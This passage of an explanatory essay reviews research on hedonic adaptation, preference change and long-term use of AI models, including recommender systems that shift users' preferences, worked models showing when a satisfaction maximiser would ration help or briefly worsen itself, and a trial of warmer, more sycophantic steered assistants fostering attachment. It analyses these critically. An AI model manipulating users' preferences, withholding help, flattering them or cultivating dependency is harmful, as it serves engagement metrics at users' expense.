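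### Liking what is familiar

People often like something more just because they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In *Listen, Learn, Like!*, 21 people heard unfamiliar melodies different numbers of times and then rated them. They preferred melodies they had heard 32 times to those they had never heard, but two or eight hearings made no clear difference.

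Repeated exposure doesn't always make people like something more. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, found that repeated smelling raised people's ratings of neutral and mildly pleasant odours but did not change their ratings of unpleasant or very pleasant ones. In *When twice is better than once*, liking rose only when other items came between the repetitions. One explanation is that people process a familiar thing more easily and take this ease as a sign that they like it. When the repetition is immediate, the ease doesn't surprise them, so they don't interpret it as liking.

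The mere exposure effect seems to conflict with the evidence on satiation. *Headlines win elections* reports that about ten exposures reliably increase liking, but thirty or more can reverse the effect for some kinds of material. The method may also matter. According to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, experiments that find rising liking usually collect ratings after all the exposures are over, whereas experiments that find fatigue collect a new rating after each exposure.

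These experiments used tunes, smells and pictures, so the idea that people also grow to like an assistant's phrasing is a guess. If they do, long-standing users who prefer the old version to a new one may do so partly because it is familiar, and their preference would be weaker evidence that the old version serves them better.

### Wanting more without liking more

People may want something more without expecting more pleasure from it. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review evidence that the brain produces wanting and liking separately. On their theory, the chemical messenger dopamine makes people want a reward, especially when something around them brings it to mind, but does not produce the pleasure of getting it.

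The idea came from experiments on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. After researchers removed 98–99% of the dopamine from the relevant parts of some rats' brains, the animals never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But they showed the normal signs of pleasure when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made other rats pursue food harder, but they didn't seem to like it any better.

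Studies of people also suggest that wanting a reward is separate from liking it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they are apathetic about seeking rewards. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they were choosing each equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

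Robinson and Berridge think that repeated, intermittent drug use makes vulnerable people's dopamine systems overreact to drug cues, even months or years after they stop. Their wanting grows while their liking stays the same or falls. This explains why people relapse long after withdrawal symptoms have gone. It also explains why addicts can be so resourceful in getting drugs, which would be surprising if addiction were only an automatic routine. Most people who try an addictive drug never reach this state. Among those who try heroin, for example, 25% to 40% become addicted. A 2026 proposal, the *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, accepts that wanting can outgrow liking but calls the theory incomplete because it barely covers what normally holds motivation back.

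If incentive-sensitisation theory is right, it exposes a weakness in Becker and Murphy's model, in which the more someone has used a good, the more they value using it again. Sensitised wanting would also make past use increase later demand, so an economist who looked only at behaviour would record it as an ordinary habit. But the person would be choosing the good more often without getting more out of it. Most of the evidence concerns drugs that act directly on the brain, and researchers would need to study chatbot users to find out whether anything similar happens to them.

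### Systems that change the preferences they serve

A recommender system that learns from people's responses can also change what those people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies induced preference shifts, which are changes in users' preferences caused by a system's choices. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content matches them or because people who hold them click more predictably. A system trained to maximise engagement over a long period can therefore score higher by moving users towards those preferences. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it would count as success on the usual measures of engagement.

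Carroll and colleagues propose that developers estimate these shifts before releasing a system, by training a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's preferences, then predicts their next choice using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. Developers can then use the model to simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a new recommender.

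The researchers then need a standard for which preference changes are acceptable. They use two "safe" reference points: the preferences users started with, and the preferences users would develop if they saw a random selection of items, which stands in for having no recommender. They score each item a user chooses by the user's preferences at the time and by both reference points, and train the recommender to maximise the total. The table gives average scores for simulated users.

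| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Maximises all three scores over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The system trained for long-term engagement scored highest when judged by the preferences it had helped to create. Judged by the preferences users began with, its choices had slightly negative value. As expected, the system trained on the total got the highest total, but it lost about 30% of the engagement. The method worked nearly as well when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of users instead of on the simulated users.

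These results come from a simulation that the researchers designed so that shifting users' preferences would benefit the recommender. They could check their estimates only because they had set those preferences themselves, and developers can't look up the preferences of real people. Their safe reference points are also deliberately cautious, so they could penalise a system for helping someone discover jazz. The comparison is harder to set up for an assistant. A random feed is a crude substitute for having no recommender, but random replies would not show how someone would have changed without an assistant.

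### Three ways to judge the same life

The 2022 method adds up scores from different sets of preferences without settling which set should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) addresses that question. Reinforcement learning usually represents what people want with one fixed reward function, R, which scores each action and its result. The paper replaces R with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. The system's actions can change both θ and the outside world.

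One of their examples, adapted from Derek Parfit, concerns a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He will pursue it only if his AI assistant encourages him, and if he becomes a poet, he will hate being one.

Suppose the assistant has four years, and that encouragement in one year makes Derek a poet in the next. Without encouragement he gives up poetry, or never starts, and has his old ambition the following year. The ambitious Derek would score each year as a poet +10, Derek the poet scores it −10, and both score any other year 0. (These figures are simplified, but they give the same best policies as the paper.)

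| Whose preferences count | Best policy | Score by that standard |
|---|---|---|
| Derek's at the start | Encourage him every year | +30 |
| Derek's in each year as he lives it | Never encourage him | 0 |
| Derek's at the end, looking back | Encourage him for three years, then stop | +30 |

Three years of poetry are a triumph by Derek's initial preferences, however miserable he is. Those years would score −30 by his preferences at the time, so the assistant should leave him alone. Judging by his final preferences gives the strangest result, because the assistant keeps him writing for three years and then lets him quit so that his ambition returns and he looks back with pride on years he hated.

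Scoring each moment by the preferences a person has at that moment can go badly wrong, though it looks sensible in the previous example. Suppose Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He scores being shown them at −100 and being left alone at +10. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who scores them at +100. Over three steps, converting Bob gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone gives 30, so a system that maximises the sum of his scores at each moment will convert him.

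Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards in all and found a serious weakness in every one:

| Standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final preferences | Ignores every earlier objection, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial preferences | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown, or make them miserable |
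| Preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Preferences at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | Often leaves the system unable to do anything |
| Preferences at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
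| One privileged set, such as fully informed preferences | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person for the worse |
| Act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Developers who never think about these standards may still be using one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement come closest to using preferences at each moment, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to the final standard, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. These matches are loose and depend on simplifying assumptions. The examples are also tiny, and show only that each standard can fail, not how often it would fail with real users.

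### Whose verdict counts

Philosophers have raised the same problem about decisions that don't involve AI. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people cannot make some large decisions, such as whether to have a first child, by working out how much they would value each outcome. They can't know what being a parent is like until they are one, and becoming one may change what they care about. Derek is in a similar position, since he formed his ambition without having lived as a poet.

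Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats such a decision rather like a decision for a group. A person's past, present and future selves each value the options in their own way, and the person chooses by weighting each self's values and adding them up. In Derek's case, let w be the weight of the ambitious Derek and 1 − w the weight of Derek the poet. Three years of poetry are then worth 30w − 30(1 − w), or 60w − 30, so the assistant should encourage him if w is more than one half. The formula makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose w.

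Weighting each self by how long it lasts would reward a system for changing people early, because the new self would have most of the years. This is why converting Bob raises the total score. Adding the scores also assumes that a 10 from one self means the same as a 10 from another, but people's use of rating scales changes with their circumstances. Bob could protect himself by scoring conspiracy theories at −1,000 instead of −100, but the converted Bob could exaggerate too.

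The 31% figure for phone use rests on one side of this dispute. It counts any use beyond what people would have chosen in advance as excess, which gives their plans priority over their choices in the moment. That is easier to defend than overruling Bob or Derek, because many participants did not have to become different people before they disagreed with their own behaviour. During the weeks they were using the apps, they said they wanted to use their phones less, and most of those who received the tool chose to set limits.

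### Learning and cultivated taste

Much preference change is harmless. Suppose a man asks an assistant to teach him about opera, and after six months he loves music he would once have walked out on. The assistant has changed his preferences, and holding him to the old ones would defeat the purpose of asking. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes people who try to acquire values they do not yet fully understand. Carroll and colleagues agree that influence can be the main point of a system, as it is in teaching and therapy. They also doubt that merely learning a new fact about the world should count as a change of preference.

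A developer may not be able to tell good influence from bad by looking at the scores. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once it has nudged her and she has more energy, she is glad and wants the nudging to continue. Her case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, but most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. No rule that uses only the numbers can give both answers.

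We therefore need to know how the change came about. It counts in a change's favour if the person asked for it, but Derek wanted to be a poet and was wrong about what it would be like. It also counts if the person learned something true, though Bob would describe his own conversion as learning. A developer can at least check whether the conspiracy theories are false without relying on Bob's judgement from before or after his conversion. The opera lover can show that he now hears things in the music that he used to miss.

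Some changes can't be checked this way. A woman who once wanted a wide circle of friends might, after two years with an assistant, prefer quiet evenings talking to it. She may have discovered what suits her, or the assistant may have made other company seem like too much effort. We can't tell which from her approval today, because it comes from the preferences in question. Her earlier self's disapproval wouldn't settle it either. A developer who trains the assistant on her current ratings is still favouring her current preferences over her earlier ones.

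## What happens when a system maximises the satisfaction of an adapting user

Even if a user's preferences never changed, their ratings would still shift as their reference level moved. To illustrate what this means for a system that maximises satisfaction, suppose someone uses an assistant every week, always wants the same thing from it, and judges each week's help against what they have come to expect. The numbers in this model do not come from real users.

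### A user with a moving reference level

Let q be the quality of the assistant's help in a given week, on a scale that ends at 100, and let r be the user's reference level. Satisfaction, s, is the difference between them:

s = q − r

Each week, the reference level moves a fraction a of the way towards the quality the user has just experienced:

next week's r = r + a(q − r)

Suppose r is 50 and a is 0.2. Quality has also been 50, so satisfaction is 0 and the user is neither pleased nor disappointed. The developer then permanently raises quality to 60. Satisfaction is 10 in the first week. The reference level rises by a fifth of that gap, to 52, so satisfaction is 8 in the second week, then 6.4, then 5.12. The gains add up to 50 points as satisfaction falls back towards 0, even though the assistant is still better than before.

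If the developer now withdraws the improvement, the user gets 50 while expecting 60. Satisfaction drops to −10, then recovers to −8 and −6.4. The losses also add up to 50, which cancels the earlier gains.

The developer has to raise quality by 2 points a week to hold satisfaction at 10, because the reference level rises that fast. Quality starts at 60, so it reaches 100 after 20 weeks, and satisfaction then fades as before. An assistant that pleased someone mainly by praising them would likewise have to praise them more each week to earn the same rating.

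### What total satisfaction measures

Since q − r is the same thing as s, the reference level rises by a × s each week. Satisfaction in any week is therefore that week's rise in the reference level divided by a. When we add up all the weeks, the rises combine into one overall change:

total satisfaction = (final r − initial r) / a

Here, a system that maximises total satisfaction is maximising the user's expectations. The formula holds however the developer varies quality. Quality cannot exceed 100, so neither can the reference level, and by the formula no schedule can produce more than (100 − 50) / 0.2 = 250 points.

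This need not be bad for the user. Excellent help raises expectations fastest, and a developer who goes straight to a quality of 100 collects almost all of the 250 points within 50 weeks. The user then has the best possible assistant, even though their satisfaction has returned to 0. But someone who has adapted to a quality of 50 also reports 0, so the developer can't tell from ratings which user is getting good help.

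### When it pays to hold improvements back

So far, a gain of 10 has counted twice as much as a gain of 5, but people may be less sensitive than that to large gains. Suppose the value a user feels is the square root of s. One week at 10 is then worth about 3.2, while two weeks at 5 are worth about 4.5 together, so spreading gains out gives a higher total.

The table compares two schedules over 50 weeks. One provides full quality immediately. The other raises quality a little each week, so that satisfaction stays at about 4.6 and quality reaches 100 only in the last week.

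| Schedule | Average quality | Total satisfaction | Total felt value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full quality at once | 100 | 250 | 67 |
| Equal weekly gains | 77 | 231 | 108 |

No schedule can score above about 111 on felt value, so a schedule of equal gains is close to the best a maximiser could do, but it gives the user a worse assistant in 49 of the 50 weeks.

A system that maximised only this week's felt value would provide full quality straight away. Recommender companies turned to long-term value because short-term signals served users badly, but in this example planning ahead gives the system a reason to ration its help. Competition might prevent this, since a rival could offer full quality immediately.

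### If part of the gain lasts

The result also depends on users adapting completely. Suppose satisfaction is instead

s = q − 0.6r

and the reference level still moves towards quality as before. With quality and expectations both at 50, satisfaction is 20. Raising quality to 60 lifts it to 30, and it then settles at 24, so 4 of the 10 points survive. The gain in satisfaction from TECHO's new houses also shrank by about 60% over roughly eight months, although the families may not have finished adapting by then.

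High quality now adds to satisfaction every week, so the total no longer depends only on the change in expectations. The case for rationing also disappears. With the square-root rule, providing full quality at once scores about 327 over 50 weeks, while the slow schedule scores about 289. We would need to know how completely users adapt and how much they value small improvements before concluding that a long-term satisfaction target would lead an assistant to hold back.

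### Habit and satiation together

Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, combine a moving reference level with satiation. If x is how much someone consumes in a period and y is how satiated they already are, then

utility = v(y + x − r) − v(y)

next r = αx + (1 − α)r

next y = γ(y + x − r)

The rule for r is the one above, with α in place of a. The number γ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next period. The function v turns gains and losses into felt value. In the examples, v is a square root for gains, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

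They ask how someone should spread a fixed budget over time. With habit alone, the best plan starts low and keeps rising, if the person's initial expectations are low enough. The reason for starting low is the same as in the 50-week example. With satiation alone, the best plan is level except for larger amounts at the beginning and end.

In another of their examples, a person chooses between two goods, A and B, ten times. A is more enjoyable, but it satiates and is slightly habit-forming, while B is neither. Someone who always picks whichever is better at that moment chooses A every time and scores 3.91, which ranks 88th among the 1,024 possible sequences. The best sequence scores 4.16. It switches to B in the second period, even though B is then worth 0.29 and A 0.42, because the break from A makes A worth 0.54 in the third period instead of 0.39. Alternating for most of the ten periods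 scores 4.12, so a rough rule gives most of the benefit of planning.

Habits complicate the case for variety because people miss a good they have got used to. Baucells and Sarin find that someone with three equally good options is best off rotating through all three if habits form very slowly (α of 0.01 or less), alternating between two and never trying the third at an α of 0.05, and sticking to one at 0.1 or more. An assistant that planned a user's leisure by this standard might therefore have a reason to discourage a new hobby. That would spare the user the displeasure of missing it but leave them with a narrower life.

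A system that maximised the user's single best moment could make them go without for a while to create a craving. People's memories of an experience depend heavily on its peak and its end, so a developer who relied on remembered enjoyment might come close to this target. In one example with a budget of 100 units, the highest peak comes from consuming 26 units, going without for several periods, and consuming the other 74 at the end. The first 26 units raise expectations, and going without turns those expectations into craving. Satisfaction peaks at 12, compared with 10 if the person saves everything for the last period.

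The model also covers people who expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones. In another example, shoppers divide 100 units between a good that satiates and one that does not. Shoppers who foresee their satiation buy 25 units of the first good, while those who ignore it buy 50. The latter expect a total utility of 22.4 but get 17.0, less than the 18.2 they could have had. A user who commits to a year's subscription after a delightful first day could make the same mistake. All these examples are calculated, and their exact results depend on the chosen parameters.

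### Rebounding bandits

A developer who wants to plan around satiation also has to learn how quickly each user tires of each thing. Computer scientists often study such problems as "multi-armed bandits", named after slot machines. A system repeatedly chooses one of several options, observes a reward, and tries to earn as much as possible in total. Most bandit methods assume that each option's average reward never changes. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let the reward fall with use and recover with rest:

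reward = b − λs

next s = γ(s + u)

Here b is the item's initial appeal, and s is now the user's satiation with it. u is 1 if the system has just shown the item and 0 otherwise, and λ is how much satiation reduces enjoyment. The full model adds random variation. The second equation is the same as the simple rule for a stock of past use in the account of habit, but a larger stock now makes the next unit less enjoyable rather than more valuable.

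If all the items have the same appeal and satiate at the same rate, an optimal strategy is to choose whatever the user would enjoy most right now. This "greedy" rule leads the system to cycle through the items, so it provides variety without planning for it.

Otherwise, the greedy rule can fail. Suppose λ is 4, γ is one half, and a favourite song is worth 7 on first hearing while another song is worth 4. Playing the favourite three times gives 7 + 5 + 4 = 16. Playing the other song in the middle gives 7 + 4 + 6 = 17. The greedy rule repeats the favourite because 5 is more than 4, and so misses the better sequence. The adverts improved the sitcom in a similar way.

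Liu and colleagues propose Explore-Estimate-Plan. The system shows each item many times in a row, estimates how quickly the user tires of it and recovers, and then plans several steps ahead. Compared with a planner that knows the true values and looks equally far ahead, its shortfall over T recommendations from K items grows no faster than √K × T^(2/3) × log T, so the average loss per recommendation shrinks towards zero as T grows. In a simulation with five items and 30 steps, planning the whole sequence took 1,610 seconds. Planning up to 15 steps ahead took under two seconds and produced nearly as much satisfaction.

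The user has to sit through repetition while the system learns. With five items and 400 recommendations, the method would begin by showing each item about a dozen times in a row. The comparison also starts each new stretch from the state the system has left the user in, so it does not count boredom carried over from earlier stretches. The model treats satiation with each item separately, although someone who is sick of one pizzeria will probably avoid others too. Because the model has no reference level, a long enough break in the model always restores the full pleasure.

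*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a later test of the assumption that rewards stay fixed. In the experiment, 78 people read the same 50 comics from five series. About half saw the series in rotation, and the rest saw ten comics from one series before moving to the next. Average enjoyment differed clearly between the two orders for three of the five series, by up to 0.57 points on a nine-point scale. The order therefore affected enjoyment within half an hour.

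That average combined two groups with opposite reactions. People who read comics less than daily enjoyed every series more in rotation, by 0.55 to 1.48 points, while daily readers enjoyed every series more in a block, by 0.39 to 0.69 points. There were only 33 daily readers, so the finding needs replication, but a system that gave everyone the variety preferred on average would have served those readers worse. In another part of the study, people who picked their own comics were the most likely to say that the selection had captured their preferences, although their total ratings were not the highest.

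### Three ways preferences might respond

In these models, past use affects enjoyment, but what the user fundamentally likes stays the same. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, let recommendations change the likes themselves. They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers, π, with one number for each feature of the content, and an item as a matching list, v. The user's rating is high when the two lists point in the same direction. Each psychological effect then has its own rule for how π changes after a recommendation:

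| Effect | Change in π | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | γ(v − π) | Preferences move towards whatever the system shows |
| Operant conditioning | γ × size of surprise × (±v − π) | Preferences move towards items that beat expectations and away from disappointing ones |
| Hedonic adaptation | γ(baseline − π) | Preferences drift back to a fixed starting point, whatever the system shows |

Here γ sets how fast the user's preferences change. Under mere exposure, a system that keeps recommending its best guess eventually makes the user's preferences match that item. The guess then looks excellent partly because the recommendations changed what the user prefers.

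Curmei and colleagues also simulated a recommender that favours items in the direction the user's preferences are already moving. A standard method provably gives the best trade-off between high ratings and varied content when a user's preferences are fixed, but the new recommender beat it on both measures for users subject to mere exposure. It did so by shifting their preferences faster, so they liked a wider range of things over time. A developer who saw only those two measures would think the system was serving users better.

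Despite its name, their rule for hedonic adaptation is quite different from the worked model. Its baseline never moves, so the system cannot raise the user's expectations, and withdrawing good content causes no special loss. The moving standard is in their rule for operant conditioning, where surprise depends on how an item compares with a weighted average of past ratings. In simulations with a greedy recommender, a user's enthusiasm builds until expectations catch up. A small disappointment then sets off a decline into boredom, and the cycle eventually restarts. The researchers found no evidence of such cycles in the psychological literature and say the cycles may reveal a flaw in the rule.

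They did not test any of the three rules on data from a real recommender. They aimed to show how researchers could move from a known effect to an equation and then to a testable prediction. They criticise a 2021 paper on preference shifts by Carroll and colleagues for skipping part of this process, because it gave simulated users a tendency to adopt convenient preferences without discussing whether real recommender users do so.

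### Does satisfaction lag behind AI capability?

Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025) argue in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI* that users quickly come to expect each new AI capability, so satisfaction grows much more slowly than performance. They express satisfaction as S = k × log(C) + b, where C is capability and k and b depend on the context.

This formula describes diminishing returns, not adaptation. Each doubling of capability adds the same amount of satisfaction, and the gain lasts as long as the capability does. If capability doubled every year, satisfaction would keep rising at a constant rate. The paper also gives the worked model's rule for a moving reference point, but the formula for satisfaction does not include that reference point.

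Ganuthula and colleagues cite a fall in ChatGPT use as a sign that novelty had worn off, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. *A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* (Polyportis, 2024), the study they cite, surveyed 222 students in the Netherlands twice, eight months apart. Their agreement that they used ChatGPT for their studies fell from 3.67 to 3.05 on a seven-point scale. The survey measured neither novelty nor satisfaction. Use fell most among students whose trust in ChatGPT had fallen most. A weaker sense of control over using it, perhaps due to new university rules, also played a part. The test statistic that Ganuthula and colleagues quote for the drop in use is for a drop in how uneasy ChatGPT made students feel. This drop in unease may be the study's best sign of adaptation, since the students seem to have got used to something unpleasant.

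They also cite *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (Bodonhelyi, Yang and Bozkir, 2024) as evidence that people soon took GPT-4 for granted. That study compared answers to users' original prompts with answers to reworded ones. People tended to prefer the answers to their own wording, and they liked GPT-4's rewordings better than those of the older GPT-3.5. Neither finding shows that anyone's expectations had risen.

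The paper's graphs are hypothetical, and it acknowledges that long-term data on AI users are scarce, but its central claim could still be right. Its advice is more troubling. It recommends revealing capabilities gradually and suggests that occasional drops in performance, followed by recovery, might increase satisfaction. It does warn that designers could exploit adaptation, and it calls for ethical checks.

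The worked model shows when such a drop would increase total felt value. Suppose a user has adapted to a quality of 60, and quality falls to 50 for one week and then returns. The user loses 10 points in the bad week and gains 10 over the following weeks, so the total doesn't change. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, the total falls. But with the square-root rule that Baucells and Sarin use, the user loses 7.1 in the bad week, and the small gains in later weeks add up to 13.4. A system that maximised felt value would then do better by making itself worse for a week. That result requires users to keep noticing improvements of half a point or less, which seems doubtful.

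### What the model predicts

If adaptation works roughly as the model assumes, users' ratings should fall while the quality of help stays the same. This prediction holds only if their reference level follows their recent experience and they keep using the rating scale in the same way. To test it, researchers would have to check that users had not moved on to harder tasks and that dissatisfied users had not left the sample.

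Satiation also predicts falling ratings, but a break should restore a satiated user's enjoyment. A user who has adapted from 50 to 60 should instead feel a loss of 10 points during a week-long break at 50. The first week after the break should then bring a gain of only 2 points, compared with 10 when the assistant first improved.

The model also predicts that permanently withdrawing an improvement will push satisfaction below its original level, even though quality is no worse than it was at the start. This can happen even if adaptation is incomplete, as long as the reference level has risen and falls slowly. To detect the effect, researchers need ratings from before the improvement, because any user might be sorry to lose a useful tool. Baucells and Sarin suggest that people may get used to improvements faster than to losses. If the reference level rises by a fifth of the gap each week but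 falls by only a tenth, the improvement adds 50 points and its withdrawal subtracts 100, so by this measure the user would have been better off if the developer had never offered it.

Finally, an excellent assistant could reduce people's enjoyment of the alternatives. Suppose a friend's quality as a listener is 55. To someone who expects 50, talking to the friend is worth +5. Once an assistant has raised that expectation to 60, the same conversation is worth −5. This happens only if the user judges both listeners by the same standard. Baucells and Sarin's model gives each good its own reference level, so it would not predict this effect.

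If people do share one standard, even the developer who provides full quality immediately may do harm. Total satisfaction is greatest when expectations end up as high as possible, and a user who has come to expect 100 would rate the conversation with the friend at −45.

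## What studies of assistant use over days, weeks and months found

If people adapt to an assistant much as families adapt to a new house, their ratings should fall even when the help stays equally good. Researchers have only recently followed users long enough to check this. Their randomised trials lasted from a few days to about a month. In longer studies, researchers did not control which assistant people used or how often they used it.

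### Making an assistant friendlier by degrees

The most informative trial varied how hard an assistant tried to form a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, confides in the user and expresses care for them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) paid 2,028 British adults, who resembled the population in age, gender and race, to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

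The simplest way to produce this behaviour is to instruct a model to be friendly, but users can then undo it. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Real participants could have made the same request and so stopped receiving the treatment assigned to their group.

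The researchers therefore changed the model from the inside. A language model converts a conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers that end in a prediction of the next word. Kirk and colleagues trained one extra list, called a steering vector, on almost 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a reserved one. They adjusted this vector, v, until adding it at one particular layer made the warm replies more probable and subtracting it made the reserved replies more probable. During the trial, the model ran on

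new activations = old activations + λv

where λ is the dose. At 0 the model behaves as it normally would, at +1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is formal and distant. The trial used these three doses and the two halfway between them. In a separate test, 297 people found the model steadily warmer as λ rose, and hardly less coherent.

Chance also decided whether people discussed their own emotional and personal concerns or debated British policy, and whether the model remembered their earlier conversations.

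Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. Over a slightly wider range of doses, its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%, so participants who preferred the warmer versions may have been responding partly to agreement. Participants were also paid a fixed wage to come back every day, so the study couldn't measure whether they would have returned anyway.

Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28 in the experiment. The warmer half of the experiment was therefore not far from what people already used.

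### Habituation to a friendly assistant

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model had been, from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the reserved versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points. People tiring of the friendly assistant therefore accounted for less than half of the change in the gap between the two.

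A moving reference level would explain both trends. If participants arrived expecting roughly the warmth of the chatbots they already knew, the friendly versions would have exceeded that expectation and the formal ones would have fallen short. The pleasant surprise and the disappointment would both have faded as their expectations adjusted. Satiation alone predicts only the fall, but it could have caused the fall while familiarity, which often increases liking, caused the rise. A long break would help to separate these explanations, but participants never had more than a weekend off.

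We also can't tell where the ratings would have settled. Kirk and colleagues fitted straight lines to them, and if those lines had continued, the remaining 4 points would have disappeared within another dozen sessions. But in the simple model of adaptation, satisfaction changes quickly at first and then levels off.

Participants' helpfulness ratings for the warm and reserved versions, by contrast, differed by only 0.2 points, and this difference stayed stable throughout the month. Perhaps people judge help against the problem they brought, which is a fairly fixed standard, but judge how engaging something is against what they have lately been used to. If so, a developer who wants a measure less distorted by adaptation should ask about help rather than enjoyment.

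That advice has limits, because the topic of conversation did affect helpfulness over time. People who talked about their personal lives initially found the model 2.6 points more engaging and 3.9 points more likeable than people who debated policy. The advantage in engagingness disappeared when ratings were averaged over the month. Their helpfulness ratings also fell relative to the policy group's, by 0.28 points per session, and averaged 4.3 points lower. The researchers could not tell from ratings alone whether the model's advice had become repetitive or the participants' problems had proved too hard for a chatbot to fix.

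The model was most engaging at a warmth dose of 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Participants felt better immediately after talking to a warm model than after talking to a reserved one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this difference also shrank over the month.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers who train on short-term preferences, as they typically do, will overestimate how much people later approve of relationship-seeking. In their trial, the warm versions were most attractive in the first session, so a developer who collected ratings only then would have missed the later decline.

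### Growing attachment

Every Friday, participants rated their attachment to the model, including how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Those who used a warm version scored 6 points higher on sadness and 10 points higher on feeling understood. They also relied on the model slightly more and felt slightly more comfortable telling it personal things.

Sadness rose by about 2 points a week on average across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the daily conversations. Their sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week over the month, also faster with the warmer versions. Excitement fades in a good friendship too, but Kirk and colleagues point out that the friends usually come to understand each other better.

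They treat the sadness ratings as a measure of wanting, but someone who has got used to a daily conversation may feel its loss without having a stronger urge to seek one out. Participants' stated intentions are closer to wanting. At the end of the month, people with a warm version rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people with a reserved one, adjusting for their answers at the start. In a separate study, a single conversation with a warm model made no clear difference to these intentions a month later.

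The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, yet 44% did it. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had talked to the model only once, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in that group. On average, participants said goodbye to warm and reserved versions about equally often. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, perhaps because they wanted a proper ending and didn't get one.

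To see how liking and wanting changed in each person, Kirk and colleagues estimated whether the two had gone up or down over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would have been in that group if the two changes were unrelated. The actual share was lower, so liking and wanting mostly moved together, and 45.2% of people came to like and want the model more. The 23.0% figure is also uncertain because each person rated their sadness only four times and the classification used only the direction of a change, not its size.

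The randomised comparison is better evidence. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology of how many people must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a reserved one, about one more showed the "liking fell, wanting rose" pattern, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the reported odds ratio, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm model showed the pattern, compared with just over 20% of those with a reserved one. Discussing personal matters with a warm model is the combination that most resembles an AI companion. People who did this had a risk about 9 points higher than people who debated policy with a reserved model, or one extra case for every 11 people.

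"Harm" is a strong word for a pattern of ratings that doesn't amount to a medical diagnosis. The comparison group used a deliberately distant assistant, and the number would be different if that group had used an ordinary model or no AI at all.

People with a warm version placed it 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. After the month, they were also 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious, although most still thought these systems were not. One conversation had no clear effect on that belief.

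### No gain in wellbeing

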